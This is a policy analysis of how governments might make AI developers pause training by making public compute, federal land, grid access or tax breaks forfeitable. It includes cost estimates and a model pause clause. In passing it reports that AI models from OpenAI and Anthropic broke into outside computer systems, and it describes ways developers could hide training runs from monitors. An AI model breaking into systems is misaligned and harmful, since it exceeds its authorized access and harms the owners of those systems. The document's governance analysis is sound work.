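Governments collected payments most regularly where officials had the least discretion. The European Commission must order recovery of unlawful aid once it finds the aid incompatible with the internal market, and Israeli companies can estimate their payment in advance. In Bochum, by contrast, officials could choose how much to demand and what to accept instead. American agencies can refuse to exercise march-in rights even if a petitioner has a reasonable case.

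Another advantage of Israel's fixed price is that the company starts the process. The company wants to complete a sale, and a foreign buyer may refuse to proceed without approval, so both have a reason to settle the bill quickly. In the other schemes, officials have to start a dispute with a recipient that would rather avoid one. This difference may explain more of Israel's record than the size of the payment does. An outright ban gives a company no such reason to approach officials, unless reporting a plan early can save its award, as under the CHIPS rule for expansions.

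The European total is weaker evidence for an independent enforcer than it appears. The Commission can overrule a government that wants to protect a company, a risk that neither the state government in the Bochum case nor an American research agency faced. But it relies on that same government to collect the money, and collection can go badly wrong, as it did in Bulgaria. The Commission is also legally required to act, so its record doesn't show whether an independent body with more discretion would do as well. Israel collects payments without an independent enforcer, which suggests that independence is not essential when the recipient needs the funder's consent.

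Four schemes are too few to separate the effects of these features, and they differ in many other ways. Most march-in petitions relied on a disputed reading of the law, so agencies might have acted on a clearer violation, such as a broken promise to manufacture in the United States. Nokia is a single case, and it became famous because so many people were angry about it. The comparison moderately supports remedies that leave officials little choice, but only weakly supports moving enforcement to another body.

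Frequent enforcement also does not mean that a condition is working, since every exit payment in Israel is for know-how that left the country. This may be acceptable if the government mainly wants a return on its money, but a funder that relied on such payments to make an AI developer pause would be selling permission to continue. The Authority's median covers only companies that went ahead with a foreign sale. Judging whether the payment keeps technology in Israel would require knowing how many companies decided against a sale because of it.

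## Public money and computing power that reach AI developers

A clawback can restrain an AI developer only if the developer holds public money or computing power that it would mind losing. Public compute is computing power that a government owns, pays for or subsidizes and allots to users. Most of it goes to universities, national laboratories and small companies. The largest developers buy their own computing power, and several now give some to the US government. The public support they receive is mainly access to federal land and relief from state and local taxes.

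### Computing power for researchers

The National Science Foundation (NSF) started the National AI Research Resource as a pilot in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and students access to computers, data and AI models from public bodies and companies. By September 2026 it had supported more than 800 projects, with help from more than 25 private partners, according to MeriTalk's *NSF Launches Operations Center for National AI Research Resource*. Senators have reintroduced a bill to establish the resource in law, but it still has no permanent status. Researchers cannot be sure that it will exist in three years, so a threat to exclude them at that point would have little effect.

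NSF is also offering $100 million for up to ten regional computing hubs, or about $10 million each if it funds all ten. According to *New NSF State and Regional AI Infrastructure Hubs*, an NSF press release on EIN Presswire, the agency will pay for coordination, training and course development, while states, universities, companies and philanthropies pool the computing power. NSF could stop its own payments if a hub's users broke a condition, but it would not own most of the machines.

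Ellen Zegura, a senior NSF official, said the agency would be "priced out" of the most powerful computing and would try to give many researchers access to the next level down, according to FedScoop's *NSF's AI agenda*. Losing that access would have little effect on a company training the most capable models.

Other governments have similar schemes. Britain's AI Research Resource gives researchers time on publicly funded supercomputers, the largest of which, Isambard-AI in Bristol, cost £225 million and has about 5,400 AI chips. In 2024 India approved a five-year program of about $1.25 billion that pays up to 40 percent of the price of chip time for start-ups, researchers and students. The most ambitious plan is the European Union's. In 2025 the European Commission set out to mobilize €20 billion for up to five "AI gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. Britain also has AI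 Growth Zones, where it helps private data centers get planning permission and grid connections. Developers in these zones receive little cash that Britain could reclaim, but losing a grid connection would be very expensive for them.

### The Genesis Mission runs partly on donated compute

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, led by the Department of Energy, in November 2025 to speed up scientific research with AI. A year later, about 15 federal agencies had committed more than $5 billion to it, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. The mission probably gives the government only a small financial stake in AI developers, because companies led just 19 of the first 278 projects. Universities led 168, national laboratories 87 and nonprofits four, The Vanguard USA's *DOE funds 12 Genesis Mission Phase II projects with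 $159M* reports. The awards are also small, with an average of about $13 million for each of the 12 second-phase projects that the department announced in October 2026.

Companies take part more often as partners than as leaders. *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission* (Wilkinson, 2026) notes that the department required large teams to include a private partner, and that the first awards involved more companies than universities or laboratories. According to MeriTalk's *Energy GENESIS*, the terms on inventions are generous, as teams usually keep what they invent and the government gets the right to use it.

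The best-known AI developers are donors to the government. In October 2026, 11 technology companies pledged $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing resources to the government's Genesis Mission. MeriTalk's *Tech Giants Commit $2.4B in AI, Computing Resources to Genesis Mission* lists $200 million from OpenAI and $150 million each from Anthropic and Google, for a total of $500 million.

The government has no subsidy to claw back when companies are the donors, and their donations may make it less willing to confront them. An agency that is short of money and relies on OpenAI's computing credits has a reason to avoid a dispute with OpenAI. Congress had not settled the mission's 2027 funding by late November. A Senate draft recommended about $468 million for the Energy Department's share, and both chambers had rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the department's AI and quantum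 office.

### Data centers on federal land

The Energy Department has also offered companies land for data centers, often at former nuclear weapons sites. In April 2025 it identified 16 possible locations. Projects far larger than the research programs have moved forward at three of them.

The department is redeveloping its old Portsmouth uranium plant in Pike County, Ohio, where SB Energy will build a data center campus and lease it to OpenAI for 20 years. Formosa Deportiva's *Nvidia backing $105 billion in financing for OpenAI data center in Ohio*, a repost of a CNBC story, reports that the chipmaker Nvidia will provide up to $105 billion in financing. The campus's first 4.25 gigawatts of computing capacity will arrive in phases from 2028. One gigawatt can power about 750,000 homes.

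The investment firm Brookfield plans a 1.8-gigawatt campus at Paducah, Kentucky, to be ready in 2031. It was still looking for tenants in July 2026, according to WTOP News' *Federal government to turn a Kentucky uranium plant into an AI data*. The department chose the contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease for a one-gigawatt center at the Savannah River Site in South Carolina. A fourth site, in Tennessee, has stalled, and the department is not taking up the private proposals it asked for there, according to Pounds' *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*.

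Private investors are paying for these campuses. The Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) describes the Paducah project, worth more than $100 billion, as privately funded. The government therefore has no large grant to reclaim, but it could take away the use of the land. For a developer short of computing power, this could be a much stronger threat than a bill for a few hundred million dollars. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has called compute "the new limited resource of the AI age", and a company that lost several gigawatts of capacity could not replace it quickly at any price.

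The government would find this threat hard to carry out. Closing the Ohio campus would strand Nvidia's financing and cost 2,500 long-term jobs.

It also has no direct agreement with most of the developers. In Ohio, OpenAI's landlord is SB Energy, and at Paducah the tenants will rent from Brookfield. A pause condition in the federal lease would bind the landlord, who could not stop a tenant's training run unless the tenant's own lease allowed it.

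Most of the known conditions on these sites concern electricity and construction. The Paducah developers will add more generation and storage than the campus needs, in line with a White House pledge to protect other customers from higher bills. According to MeriTalk's *NNSA Selects Amentum for AI Data Center Project*, the Savannah River lease will depend on permits and on safety and security reviews. RAND's *AI Data Center Siting on Federal Lands* recommends formal guidelines on how the partners in such projects should divide risks and security duties. None of these conditions covers the training or release of AI models. Savannah River may be the easiest place to add such a condition, because in July the parties still had to negotiate the lease.

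### Local tax breaks and a power supply that the utility can cut

OpenAI plans to build a $20 billion data center in Georgia, and local officials say it will get a 50 percent property tax reduction for 15 years, according to Sostav's *OpenAI увеличила план инвестиций в ИИ до $750 млрд*. If the normal tax rate were 1 percent and the data center kept its full value, OpenAI would save $100 million a year, or $1.5 billion in total. The true figure is probably lower, since AI chips lose value quickly.

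Many states also exempt data center equipment from sales tax, which can be worth more. Brookfield expects about 70 percent of the spending at Paducah to go to equipment. At a 6 percent sales tax rate, an exemption on $70 billion of equipment would be worth $4.2 billion. But the benefit goes to the company that buys the chips, which may be a landlord or supplier instead of the developer.

The recipient earns a tax break gradually, so a state can withhold the break for the remaining years. In the property tax example, Georgia could still withhold $1 billion after five years. But each state controls only the breaks it gives, and a developer with campuses in six states would lose only part of its benefits if one state withheld its breaks.

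This stake may also be shrinking, because some places are turning against data centers, and a state that refuses a developer's data center cannot later threaten to withdraw its tax break. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI δεσμεύεται για διαφάνεια στα νέα data centers της* (2026) reports that in November 2026, voters backed restrictions on data centers or rejected proposals favoring them in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states. New York has put a moratorium on new data centers, according to Semafor's *OpenAI to spend more on data centers*.

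The Georgia project has a suspension clause of a kind. OpenAI's agreement with Georgia Power lets the utility cut the site's supply by up to 1,000 megawatts, almost a third of the planned maximum of 3,200, when demand on the grid is high. The trigger is easy to measure, and OpenAI does not decide when it has occurred. But the clause falls well short of a pause obligation, because OpenAI can choose which work to stop and can move a training run to another site.

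OpenAI has also promised to provide financial guarantees before major spending on a site begins, so that other electricity customers do not pay if it delays, shrinks or cancels the project. Developers will apparently accept outside control over their power supply and put up money in advance in return for a grid connection.

### The tax credit OpenAI asked for

In October 2025 OpenAI asked the White House to expand the section 48D credit from chip plants to AI data centers. The request appears to have failed, since more than a year later the credit still covers only chip plants and is due to end for projects begun after 2026. *CHIPS Act Tax Credit*, an analysis by the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank that wants the credit to expire, reports that the Republican chair and senior Democrat of the Senate Finance Committee both support extending it. Industry groups want Congress to expand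 it as well, possibly in a tax bill at the end of the year.

An expansion to data centers looks unlikely. The senior Democrat, Ron Wyden, has proposed new taxes on data centers, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, has introduced a bill to deny them tax breaks. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's proposals to Congress in November 2026 include wider tax incentives for clean electricity and faster upgrades to power lines.

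The existing credit helps AI developers indirectly by subsidizing the plants that make their chips. But the chipmakers claim the credit and would owe any recapture, so it gives the government strong leverage over Intel and none over OpenAI. The Cato Institute found at least $14.7 billion of credits in company filings, including $9.9 billion at Intel. In 2025 alone, Intel recorded $5.4 billion in credits, seven times what it recorded in CHIPS grants.

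### CHIPS research money for AI hardware

Commerce has put some of its CHIPS research budget into companies that use AI or build hardware for it. The largest award so far is $500 million to SandboxAQ, which will use AI to develop new materials for making chips, according to GAO. In July 2026 Commerce also signed seven letters of intent worth up to $874 million. *Commerce Department Signs $874M in CHIPS Act R&D Incentives* (Jamison, 2026) lists $245 million for Kepler to develop AI memory and $75 million for Extropic, which is working on an unusual type of processor. GlobalFoundries, an established chipmaker, would receive the most, up to $300 million.

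These awards come with more conditions than public compute does. Commerce can require a recipient to hand over shares, royalties or licenses to its intellectual property. Mondaq also lists requirements on domestic production, research security and reporting, and foreign entities of concern cannot apply. The security terms protect American technology from foreign rivals but do not limit how powerful a model the recipient may train.

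SandboxAQ comes closest to an AI developer with a large federal grant at stake, but it is a materials company and so an unlikely target for a pause obligation. The chip companies do not train the models that a pause would mainly cover. The seven letters of intent are more useful as a chance to add conditions, which Commerce can do until it signs the final awards.

### What a pause would cost a large developer

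Anthropic has published unusually detailed accounts because it has applied to sell shares to the public. *Anthropic’s S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026) reports its revenue for the first half of 2026. At the end of July, a Reuters source put its annualized revenue above $65 billion. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* cites media reports of $16.8 billion in the third quarter, or about $67 billion a year.

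Suppose a pause would cost the company 10 percent of a year's revenue, or $6.7 billion, and a breach would carry an 80 percent chance of losing its public support. If that support were a $500 million compute grant, the expected loss from refusing to pause would be $400 million, about a seventeenth of what the company would save. The grant would have to be worth about $8.4 billion to make pausing worthwhile. A $500 million grant could enforce only a pause that cost no more than about two days' revenue.

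The answer depends heavily on the assumptions.

| Cost of the pause | Stake needed if 80 percent of breaches lead to forfeiture | Stake needed if 30 percent do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 percent of annual revenue ($0.67 billion) | $0.84 billion | $2.2 billion |
| 10 percent ($6.7 billion) | $8.4 billion | $22 billion |
| 25 percent ($16.8 billion) | $21 billion | $56 billion |

The 80 percent figure is reasonable for computing time that the government has not yet delivered, but optimistic for money it has already paid.

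The 10 percent figure is a guess, but a rough check supports it for a pause of about six weeks. A company that stops training a new model can keep selling its old ones, so a pause would reduce its growth more than its current sales. Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose by $5.2 billion between the second and third quarters. If it kept adding that much each quarter and a pause delayed that growth by six weeks, its revenue would be about $2.4 billion lower in each later quarter, or $9.6 billion lower over a year. This estimate is probably too high, because some growth would continue without a new model and the company might catch up later.

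A pause could also cost far more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion. The company would have to keep paying for them during a pause. On his reading of the filing, Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals unless it uses its models to build better ones, and will not slow down alone. A company that believes this would demand a very high price to pause while its competitors continued, and its investors might too. Bankers and investors had recently discussed valuing Anthropic at $1.5 trillion, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to press ahead with data-center expansion despite midterm sweep*. A 1 percent fall from that valuation would be $15 billion.

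A fixed stake also quickly becomes less effective when a company is growing this fast. In the main example, the stake needed would have been $5.8 billion at Anthropic's second-quarter revenue of $11.6 billion, and $8.4 billion one quarter later. Chipmakers' restrictions last ten years, but a grant large enough to restrain an AI developer in June might have been too small by September.

Anthropic had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June, according to The Tribune's *Anthropics IPO filing reveals 1,300% revenue growth, USD 132.9 billion accumulated deficit*. It could afford to repay a grant, so a funder would not face the problem Massachusetts had with a bankrupt solar company. But $500 million is less than half a percent of those reserves, so losing it would change little.

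Extending the section 48D credit to data centers could create a large enough stake. A 35 percent credit on $24 billion of investment, slightly more than OpenAI is spending on its Georgia campus, would be $8.4 billion. If all $750 billion OpenAI plans to invest by 2030 qualified, its credits would be about $262 billion.

The credit would be a very expensive way to gain leverage over developers. OpenAI is planning these data centers without it, so the public would be paying mostly for the right to take the money back. The credit would also encourage developers to build more computing capacity, which makes little sense for a government worried about how fast they are moving. If a developer rented the building and the chips, its landlord would owe the recapture when the developer refused to pause.

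A government could get more from benefits that developers already want and cannot easily buy elsewhere, such as federal land and grid connections. These are harder to value, and the government would sometimes be reluctant to withdraw them. But it would not have to spend billions of dollars to create them.

### Groups that depend on public compute

The calculation is very different for a university group. Suppose a team is still due $10 million in public funding and computing time, and a three-month pause would cost it $1 million in salaries and lost work. With the same 80 percent chance of forfeiture, breaking the promise would cost it $8 million on average, eight times as much as pausing. The team probably has no other way to get so much computing power, and it may need the same agency for its next project, which adds to the pressure to pause.

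The funder can enforce this without going to court, because it controls access to the machines and can stop allotting time on them. It can also see how much computing time a project uses, though this alone may not show what the team is training.

Such groups are rarely the ones a pause is meant to stop. Most of them use AI to study fusion, proteins or new materials, and NSF expects to be unable to afford the most powerful systems. A pause condition on their computing time would be easy to enforce, but it would prevent little and add paperwork to hundreds of harmless projects. An agency could avoid most of that paperwork by applying the condition only to very large training runs.

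Start-ups that train large models on public compute are a more promising case. In 2025 India chose Sarvam AI to build a national language model and gave it subsidized use of about 4,000 advanced chips. Such a company has commercial ambitions and may train fairly capable models, but it could not easily replace the subsidized computing power. Europe's gigafactories could put more developers in the same position if they open on the planned scale. Governments would have the most leverage while these companies were small, and would lose it as the companies found private investors and bought their own chips.

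## How a forfeitable pause condition could be written

Several recent proposals would attach new conditions to public support for AI, some of them related to safety. As of December 2026, no known proposal would make a developer forfeit that support for failing to pause.

### Proposals that come close

The toughest remedies are in *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI*, by the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies. It would attach automatic, proportional clawbacks to every kind of federal help for data centers, from grants and loans to tax breaks and fast permits. Agencies would check compliance against independent records, such as utility invoices and wage data, rather than accept a company's assurances. A repeat offender would lose its support, repay it with interest and be ineligible for more. Limits would apply to the parent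 company and all its subsidiaries and joint ventures, so a developer could not escape them by putting a data center into a new company. The institute cites the CHIPS Technology Clawback as a strong example, but its own conditions cover matters such as jobs, electricity, executive pay and share buybacks, and none concerns what a developer trains in the data center.

Law professor Andrew Leahey similarly argues in *OpenAI's Tax Subsidy Efforts Amount to Silicon Valley Socialism* (Bloomberg Government, 2025) that AI companies that receive tax credits should face clawbacks if the promised jobs or local benefits do not appear.

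Safety proposals rely more on rewards. The *AI Security Tax Incentives Memo* (2025) from ARI, an American advocacy group, proposes a 25 percent tax credit for AI security research, available to companies that spend more than they did the year before and publish their findings. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that governments offer energy, land, faster permits and physical protection to developers that accept oversight of the models they use internally. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, would tie federal help for advanced data centers to security standards adapted from defense contracting.

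In August 2026 the Institute for Progress also set out how the government might "pace" automated AI research (using AI to build better AI). More than 1,300 employees of AI companies had asked for that option in July. The institute proposed defining thresholds for the riskiest research. A company that exceeded one would get incentives to move staff and computing power into safety work or new products. The risk of losing public support could be one such incentive.

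The US government briefly had lease terms that would have made a pause condition easier to enforce. In January 2025 President Biden ordered the Defense and Energy departments to offer federal sites for private AI data centers. The order (Federal Register, 2025) required applicants to describe the frontier training they planned to do there. Leases were to require security standards for model weights, disclosure of investors, and an agreement with the government's AI Safety Institute on evaluating models developed or run at the site. An agency with such a lease would know roughly what a developer was training and have a way to test it. But none of the order's ten lease terms required a developer to pause or repay anything, and President Trump replaced the order that July. According to the National Law Review, the White House complained that Biden's order would have burdened data centers with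 pages of diversity and climate requirements.

The closest thing to a forfeitable stake comes from *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), which considers how the United States could convince rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. One idea, which the paper describes as speculative, is for the United States to place money, assets or AI chips with a third party and forfeit them if it breaks its word. For example, it could keep chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely, and that country could seize or destroy them after a breach.

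They see three difficulties. If the stake is returned on a schedule, the United States could wait for it and then break the promise. A stake large enough to matter may be politically impossible, and could become trivial if AI makes the country much richer. The United States might also take the stake back by force. The problems of timing and size apply to AI companies too, but a company is unlikely to seize a government data center. Public compute already works much like their foreign chips, since the developer uses the machines while the funder keeps control of them.

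Other proposals would enforce a pause without a stake. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) would prevent training above a set amount of computation by restricting access to chips and data centers or by controlling the hardware itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that a user could lock to a set of rules for a fixed period and could not unlock early. A reliable lock would be better than a clawback because it would stop the training instead of charging for it, but a funder can write a clawback without new hardware.

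### A model clause

The clause below is an illustration and is not taken from any law or agreement. It is written for a case in which a public agency gives a mid-sized developer cash and computing time. A real clause would need much longer definitions.

1. **Parties.** This condition binds the company, any parent that controls it, and every other company under the same control. The parent guarantees repayment.
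2. **What must stop.** During a pause, no party may start or continue training a model that will take more than 10²⁶ operations in total, on any machine in any country. All training that goes into one model counts toward the total. The parties may still sell existing models, repair security faults and test for dangers.
3. **Baseline.** At signing, the company lists every large computing cluster it owns or rents, every large training run under way, and its best scores on the tests in the annex. It updates the list each quarter. Listing a run does not exempt it from a pause.
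4. **Trigger.** A pause begins if an outside assessor confirms that one of the company's models has broken into a computer system without permission, or has reached a danger score in the annex. The agency chooses and pays the assessor, who has five days to decide. If the company obstructs a test, the assessor treats the danger score as reached.
5. **Notice.** The company tells the agency 14 days before it starts a run above the limit, and within 72 hours of discovering a break-in.
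6. **Verification.** The agency checks its own machines from their logs. Elsewhere, the assessor may inspect job records, cloud bills and power use, and may interview staff in private. The chief executive certifies the records every month.
7. **Time to stop.** The company must stop within 24 hours of a pause notice. It then has three more days in which it can stop without owing money. It may appeal, but only after stopping. If it wins, the agency pays its costs up to an agreed limit.
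8. **Remedies.** If the company is still training after 24 hours, the agency suspends its access to public machines and holds all payments. After the three extra days, the company repays 5 percent of the support it has received for each further day of training. After seven of those days it also loses everything not yet delivered. If it finishes the run, hides a run or falsifies a record, it loses the whole award.
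9. **End.** A pause ends when the assessor confirms that the company has fixed the problem, and after 60 days at the latest. Each day of training after the 24-hour deadline adds a day. The condition itself lasts until three years after the last computing time is delivered, and the agency keeps a tenth of the cash until then.

A break-in is easier to prove than a dangerous score. OpenAI's agents would have met the break-in trigger when they entered Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, whereas Anthropic had difficulty applying its own danger thresholds. The second trigger therefore depends only on whether a model reached a score that both sides accepted at signing. This leaves less to argue about but will sometimes stop a harmless model, so the clause includes a time limit to keep an unnecessary pause from becoming too expensive.

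*The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, could supply the assessors. Under the bill, licensed outside organizations would review the safety frameworks and practices of the largest developers. The clause lets the agency choose among these assessors because an assessor that depends on developers for its next job has a reason to please them.

Other parts of the bill would make the clause easier to administer. Fist, Khan and colleagues explain in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* that developers would have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents, including those involving models they use only internally. One report could then satisfy both the statute and the clause. The forum post *Congress moves at tech pace* adds that the bill would create a public register of large developers and require them to disclose their ultimate owners.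 This would help an agency identify the companies the clause binds.

The operations limit and the advance notice follow *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), which describes 10²⁶ operations as a standard threshold for closer scrutiny and proposes that developers notify the government before any frontier run. The paper predicted that only a few companies would reach the limit, once or twice a year each. Companies train more often now, but the notices would still take little work.

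The short deadline is reasonable because developers save copies of a model throughout training and can resume from the latest one. Stopping leaves expensive chips idle, but it does not usually ruin the run.

### The clause, day by day

Suppose a developer has a $600 million award, with $480 million in computing time over two years and $120 million in cash. Ten months in, it has used $200 million of the computing time and received $60 million of the cash, so $340 million remains. It is also training a new model on chips it rents privately. The training run is above the limit and will take 45 days.

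| Day | What happens | What the developer loses |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The developer reports that one of its existing models broke into a supplier's server two days earlier. | Nothing |
| 3 | The assessor confirms the break-in and the agency orders a pause. The new model has had 30 days of training. | Nothing yet |
| 4 | The deadline passes. The developer keeps training, arguing that the new model had no part in the break-in. | Access to public machines, worth about $670,000 a day, and all payments |
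| 7 | The three extra days run out. | From now on, $13 million for each further day |
| 10 | The developer stops. The agency restores its access for safety testing and other permitted work. | $39 million, for three days |
| 38 | The assessor confirms that the developer has fixed the fault. | Nothing more |
| 44 | The pause ends, six days later than it would have if the developer had stopped on time. | Nothing more |
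| 52 | The new model is finished. | Nothing more |

If the developer had stopped on Day 4, it would have had 14 days of training left instead of eight, but it could have resumed on Day 38 and still finished on Day 52. The overrun therefore gained it nothing and cost it $39 million. Without the rule that adds a day for each day of delay, every developer would be tempted to use its three free days.

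The developer would be most tempted to ignore the pause completely. It could then finish on Day 18, 34 days earlier, but would risk losing the whole award. If the agency is certain to detect the breach, has an 80 percent chance of withholding the undelivered $340 million and has a 30 percent chance of recovering the $260 million already provided, the expected loss is $350 million. That would probably deter a mid-sized company, but it would not deter Anthropic if a pause cost it $6.7 billion, about nineteen times as much.

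The scenario also depends on the agency knowing about the private run, which it did because the developer gave notice 14 days before starting. A developer that gave no notice might have finished the run before anyone asked.

### How a training run differs from a chip plant

A chip plant takes years to build, so Commerce can take 209 days to review an expansion without much harm while construction is under way. AI development moves faster. David Robinson, who recently left OpenAI's safety team, says in the Los Angeles Times' *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump’s calls* (2026) that "the time between model generations is measured in weeks". A cluster of 100,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 29 days. In the scenario, the developer could train and release its model before such a review was a quarter finished.

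A pause clause therefore has to make the company stop first and argue afterward. This is harder on the company than the CHIPS procedure, particularly a small one that may run out of money while it waits. The company would get some compensation if the assessor was wrong, but that would not restore any lead it had lost over a rival.

A chip plant is also hard to hide, but a developer can train a model on chips it already uses to serve customers, so an outsider may notice no change at the site. The operator of a public supercomputer can see the jobs on its machines, but a developer barred from them can continue training elsewhere.

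Researchers have proposed ways to monitor developers more closely. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) lists customs records, remote monitoring of data centers and their energy use, identity checks on cloud customers, and inspections. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) aims to let outsiders verify how a developer has used its computing power, down to specific training runs. A funding agreement can require inspections and access to cloud bills, but it cannot create customs checks or new chips. The hardware is also immature, and in its August report the Institute for Progress was still recommending prototypes, test facilities and a first fully verifiable data center. Until these exist, an agency would depend mainly on company records, staff who report problems, and cloud suppliers.

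Counting operations resembles counting wafers, but a limit on operations becomes outdated faster. As training methods improve, developers need fewer operations to reach the same ability, so a limit fixed in 2027 may miss dangerous models by 2030. *The Closing Window* (2026) describes an international regime that would deal with this by restricting research into more efficient training and into spreading a training run across several sites. A grant agreement cannot do that, but it could give the agency the right to lower the limit each year by a published formula. This would leave less room for the kind of private amendments that weakened job targets in Texas.

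A company can close a plant it expanded illegally, but a finished model can be copied in hours. *The Closing Window* argues that containing a model's dangerous abilities after training would mean monitoring even small clusters able to run it, and that not training such models would be far cheaper. Full repayment on Day 18 would punish the developer but leave it with the model. The agency should therefore also be able to ask a court to order the company to stop, as Commerce can under the guardrails in Intel's agreement.

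The most awkward difference from chip subsidies is that an AI developer can avoid a dangerous finding by not testing for one. A chipmaker knows whether it has built a cleanroom, but a developer may not know what a model can do until someone tests it carefully. If a bad result means weeks of idle chips, the developer's staff have a reason to test less thoroughly or delay testing. The clause reduces this problem by giving the tests to an outside assessor and treating obstruction as a bad result, though the assessor will still know less about the model than the people who built it.

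Incident reports have the same problem. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed break-ins by their own models, and they might have disclosed less if each report could have led to a month-long pause in training. The clause could shorten the pause for a company that reports promptly and lengthen it if the agency learns of the incident from someone else first. A legal duty to report, like the one in the FRONTIER Act, would help more because it would apply whether or not the company held a public award.

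### Developers that can do without the money

Leading developers could refuse an award that came with this clause. In November 2025, Sam Altman wrote that OpenAI did not "have or want government guarantees" for its data centers, according to Bloomberg Law's *Altman Says OpenAI Doesn’t Want a Government Bailout for AI* (2025).

Developers do want some kinds of help, though. A day before Altman's statement, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said that a federal guarantee "can really drop the cost of the financing" and let a company borrow more against its assets. Quartz's *OpenAI walks back remarks about government support for its AI spending spree* reports that she soon withdrew the remark, saying the word "backstop" had muddied her point. A guarantee that lowered the interest rate on $20 billion of debt by two percentage points would still save a developer $400 million a year.

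A loan guarantee is difficult to forfeit, however, because the government makes the promise to the lenders, who aren't responsible for the developer's breach. An agency could instead charge the developer an annual fee for the guarantee and raise it sharply after a breach. The threat of losing land and grid connections would still give the developer a stronger reason to comply, and the condition could also make protection against foreign spies forfeitable.

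Some developers might sign if their rivals did. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) considers a pledge by AI companies to share extremely large profits, and suggests it should bind a company only once all its competitors have signed. A pause condition could work the same way, which would answer Anthropic's objection to stopping alone. But any large developer could then block the arrangement by refusing, and Google and Meta have already declined to sign the much weaker Paris declaration.

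The companies could also worry that a rival would let its commitment lapse at a convenient moment. For lockable devices, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* proposes renewing each commitment well before the old one expires, so that everyone else would have warning if a party failed to renew. An agency could similarly require a company to give a year's public notice before leaving the program.

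If the companies still refuse the subsidy, a government that wants them to pause has to use regulation. For example, Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that a bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would make every developer above a computing threshold submit its models for federal testing before release, with steep daily fines for those that did not. A developer could not avoid these requirements by turning down a grant, and the fine could exceed any subsidy it had received.

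### Paying for the speed one wants to limit

Public compute helps developers train better models sooner. A government that provides it to gain the power to stop training may therefore hasten the danger it is worried about. If $480 million of computing time lets a company reach the frontier a year early, a 60-day pause offsets only 60 days of that year.

The easiest way to avoid speeding up development is to attach the clause only to support that the government would provide anyway. The AI Now Institute insists on this for its own conditions and argues that no one should use them to justify more money for the industry. It would prefer Congress to repeal the existing subsidies first. The drawback of this approach is that developers could forfeit only the support they already receive.

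A harder problem is that computing power a developer cannot get elsewhere, and so would fear losing, also speeds up its work. If the developer could easily buy the computing power elsewhere, having it would not speed up its work much, but losing it would not hurt much either. A funder cannot avoid this tradeoff by changing the amount it provides.

A pause condition may work better when attached to a different kind of help, such as physical security, which protects a developer's models from theft without directly making them more capable. A tax credit for security research, like the one ARI proposes, might also do little to speed up AI development. But forfeiture would then take security money from a developer just after it had shown itself to be careless. A funder could avoid that by demanding repayment from the developer's general funds and leaving the security services in place.

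### A government that wants to win the race

The government providing the subsidy may not want anyone to pause. The Los Angeles Times reports that President Trump repealed his predecessor's AI order on the first day of his second term, ended a requirement that developers share safety test results, and later tried to block state regulation. His administration treats fast development as essential to beating China. Officials with that aim would hesitate to trigger a pause at an American company and might amend the clause to avoid one.

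Patell and Guest describe a related difficulty in promises between countries, which they call the type shift problem. A promise that is credible today may not be credible later, because officials leave and those who remain change their views. President Biden's lease terms, for example, lasted about six months.

An agency can protect the clause to some extent by leaving itself fewer decisions. In the model clause, the assessor decides whether the trigger has occurred, and a daily rate sets the repayment. But the agency still chooses the assessor and sends the pause notice. Congress could go further by writing the trigger and the rate into a statute and requiring the agency to publish every finding, though a later Congress could undo that too.

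Even a government that favors fast AI development sometimes wants to slow it down. Representative Ted Lieu has complained that the Commerce Department "awkwardly" used an export law to temporarily keep Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models from release because of their hacking abilities. Mandiner's *Kikapcsolási jogot adnának az amerikai kormánynak a mesterséges intelligencia fölött* (2026), a Hungarian news report, says that Lieu's July bill would create a formal procedure for AI incidents, with responses ranging from an initial slowdown to a complete stop. Officials who have had to improvise once may see the value of a contract that gives them this power in advance.

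A government that wants growth also has a historical reason to set terms early. Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025) compares AI with the American railroads of the nineteenth century. The government took on much of the risk of building the railroads without setting clear expectations for the companies' behavior, and Congress later had to step in to correct the results. The comparison supports attaching conditions in general, but it is weaker support for a pause because the railroads' customers needed fair access to the tracks rather than less rail service.

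### Conditions that reach beyond the funded activity

A developer could take the public money, keep training on its own machines, and argue in court that the government had no right to control those machines. American law gives this argument some support, mainly where a condition limits speech.

The leading case concerned a law that offered $15 billion to organizations fighting HIV and AIDS abroad, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society*. Recipients could not spend the money promoting prostitution, and they had to adopt a policy opposing it. Chief Justice Roberts's opinion in *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (2013) struck down the policy requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (2013) explains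 that the government has wide latitude over the message it pays for but may not use the money to control what a recipient says outside the program.

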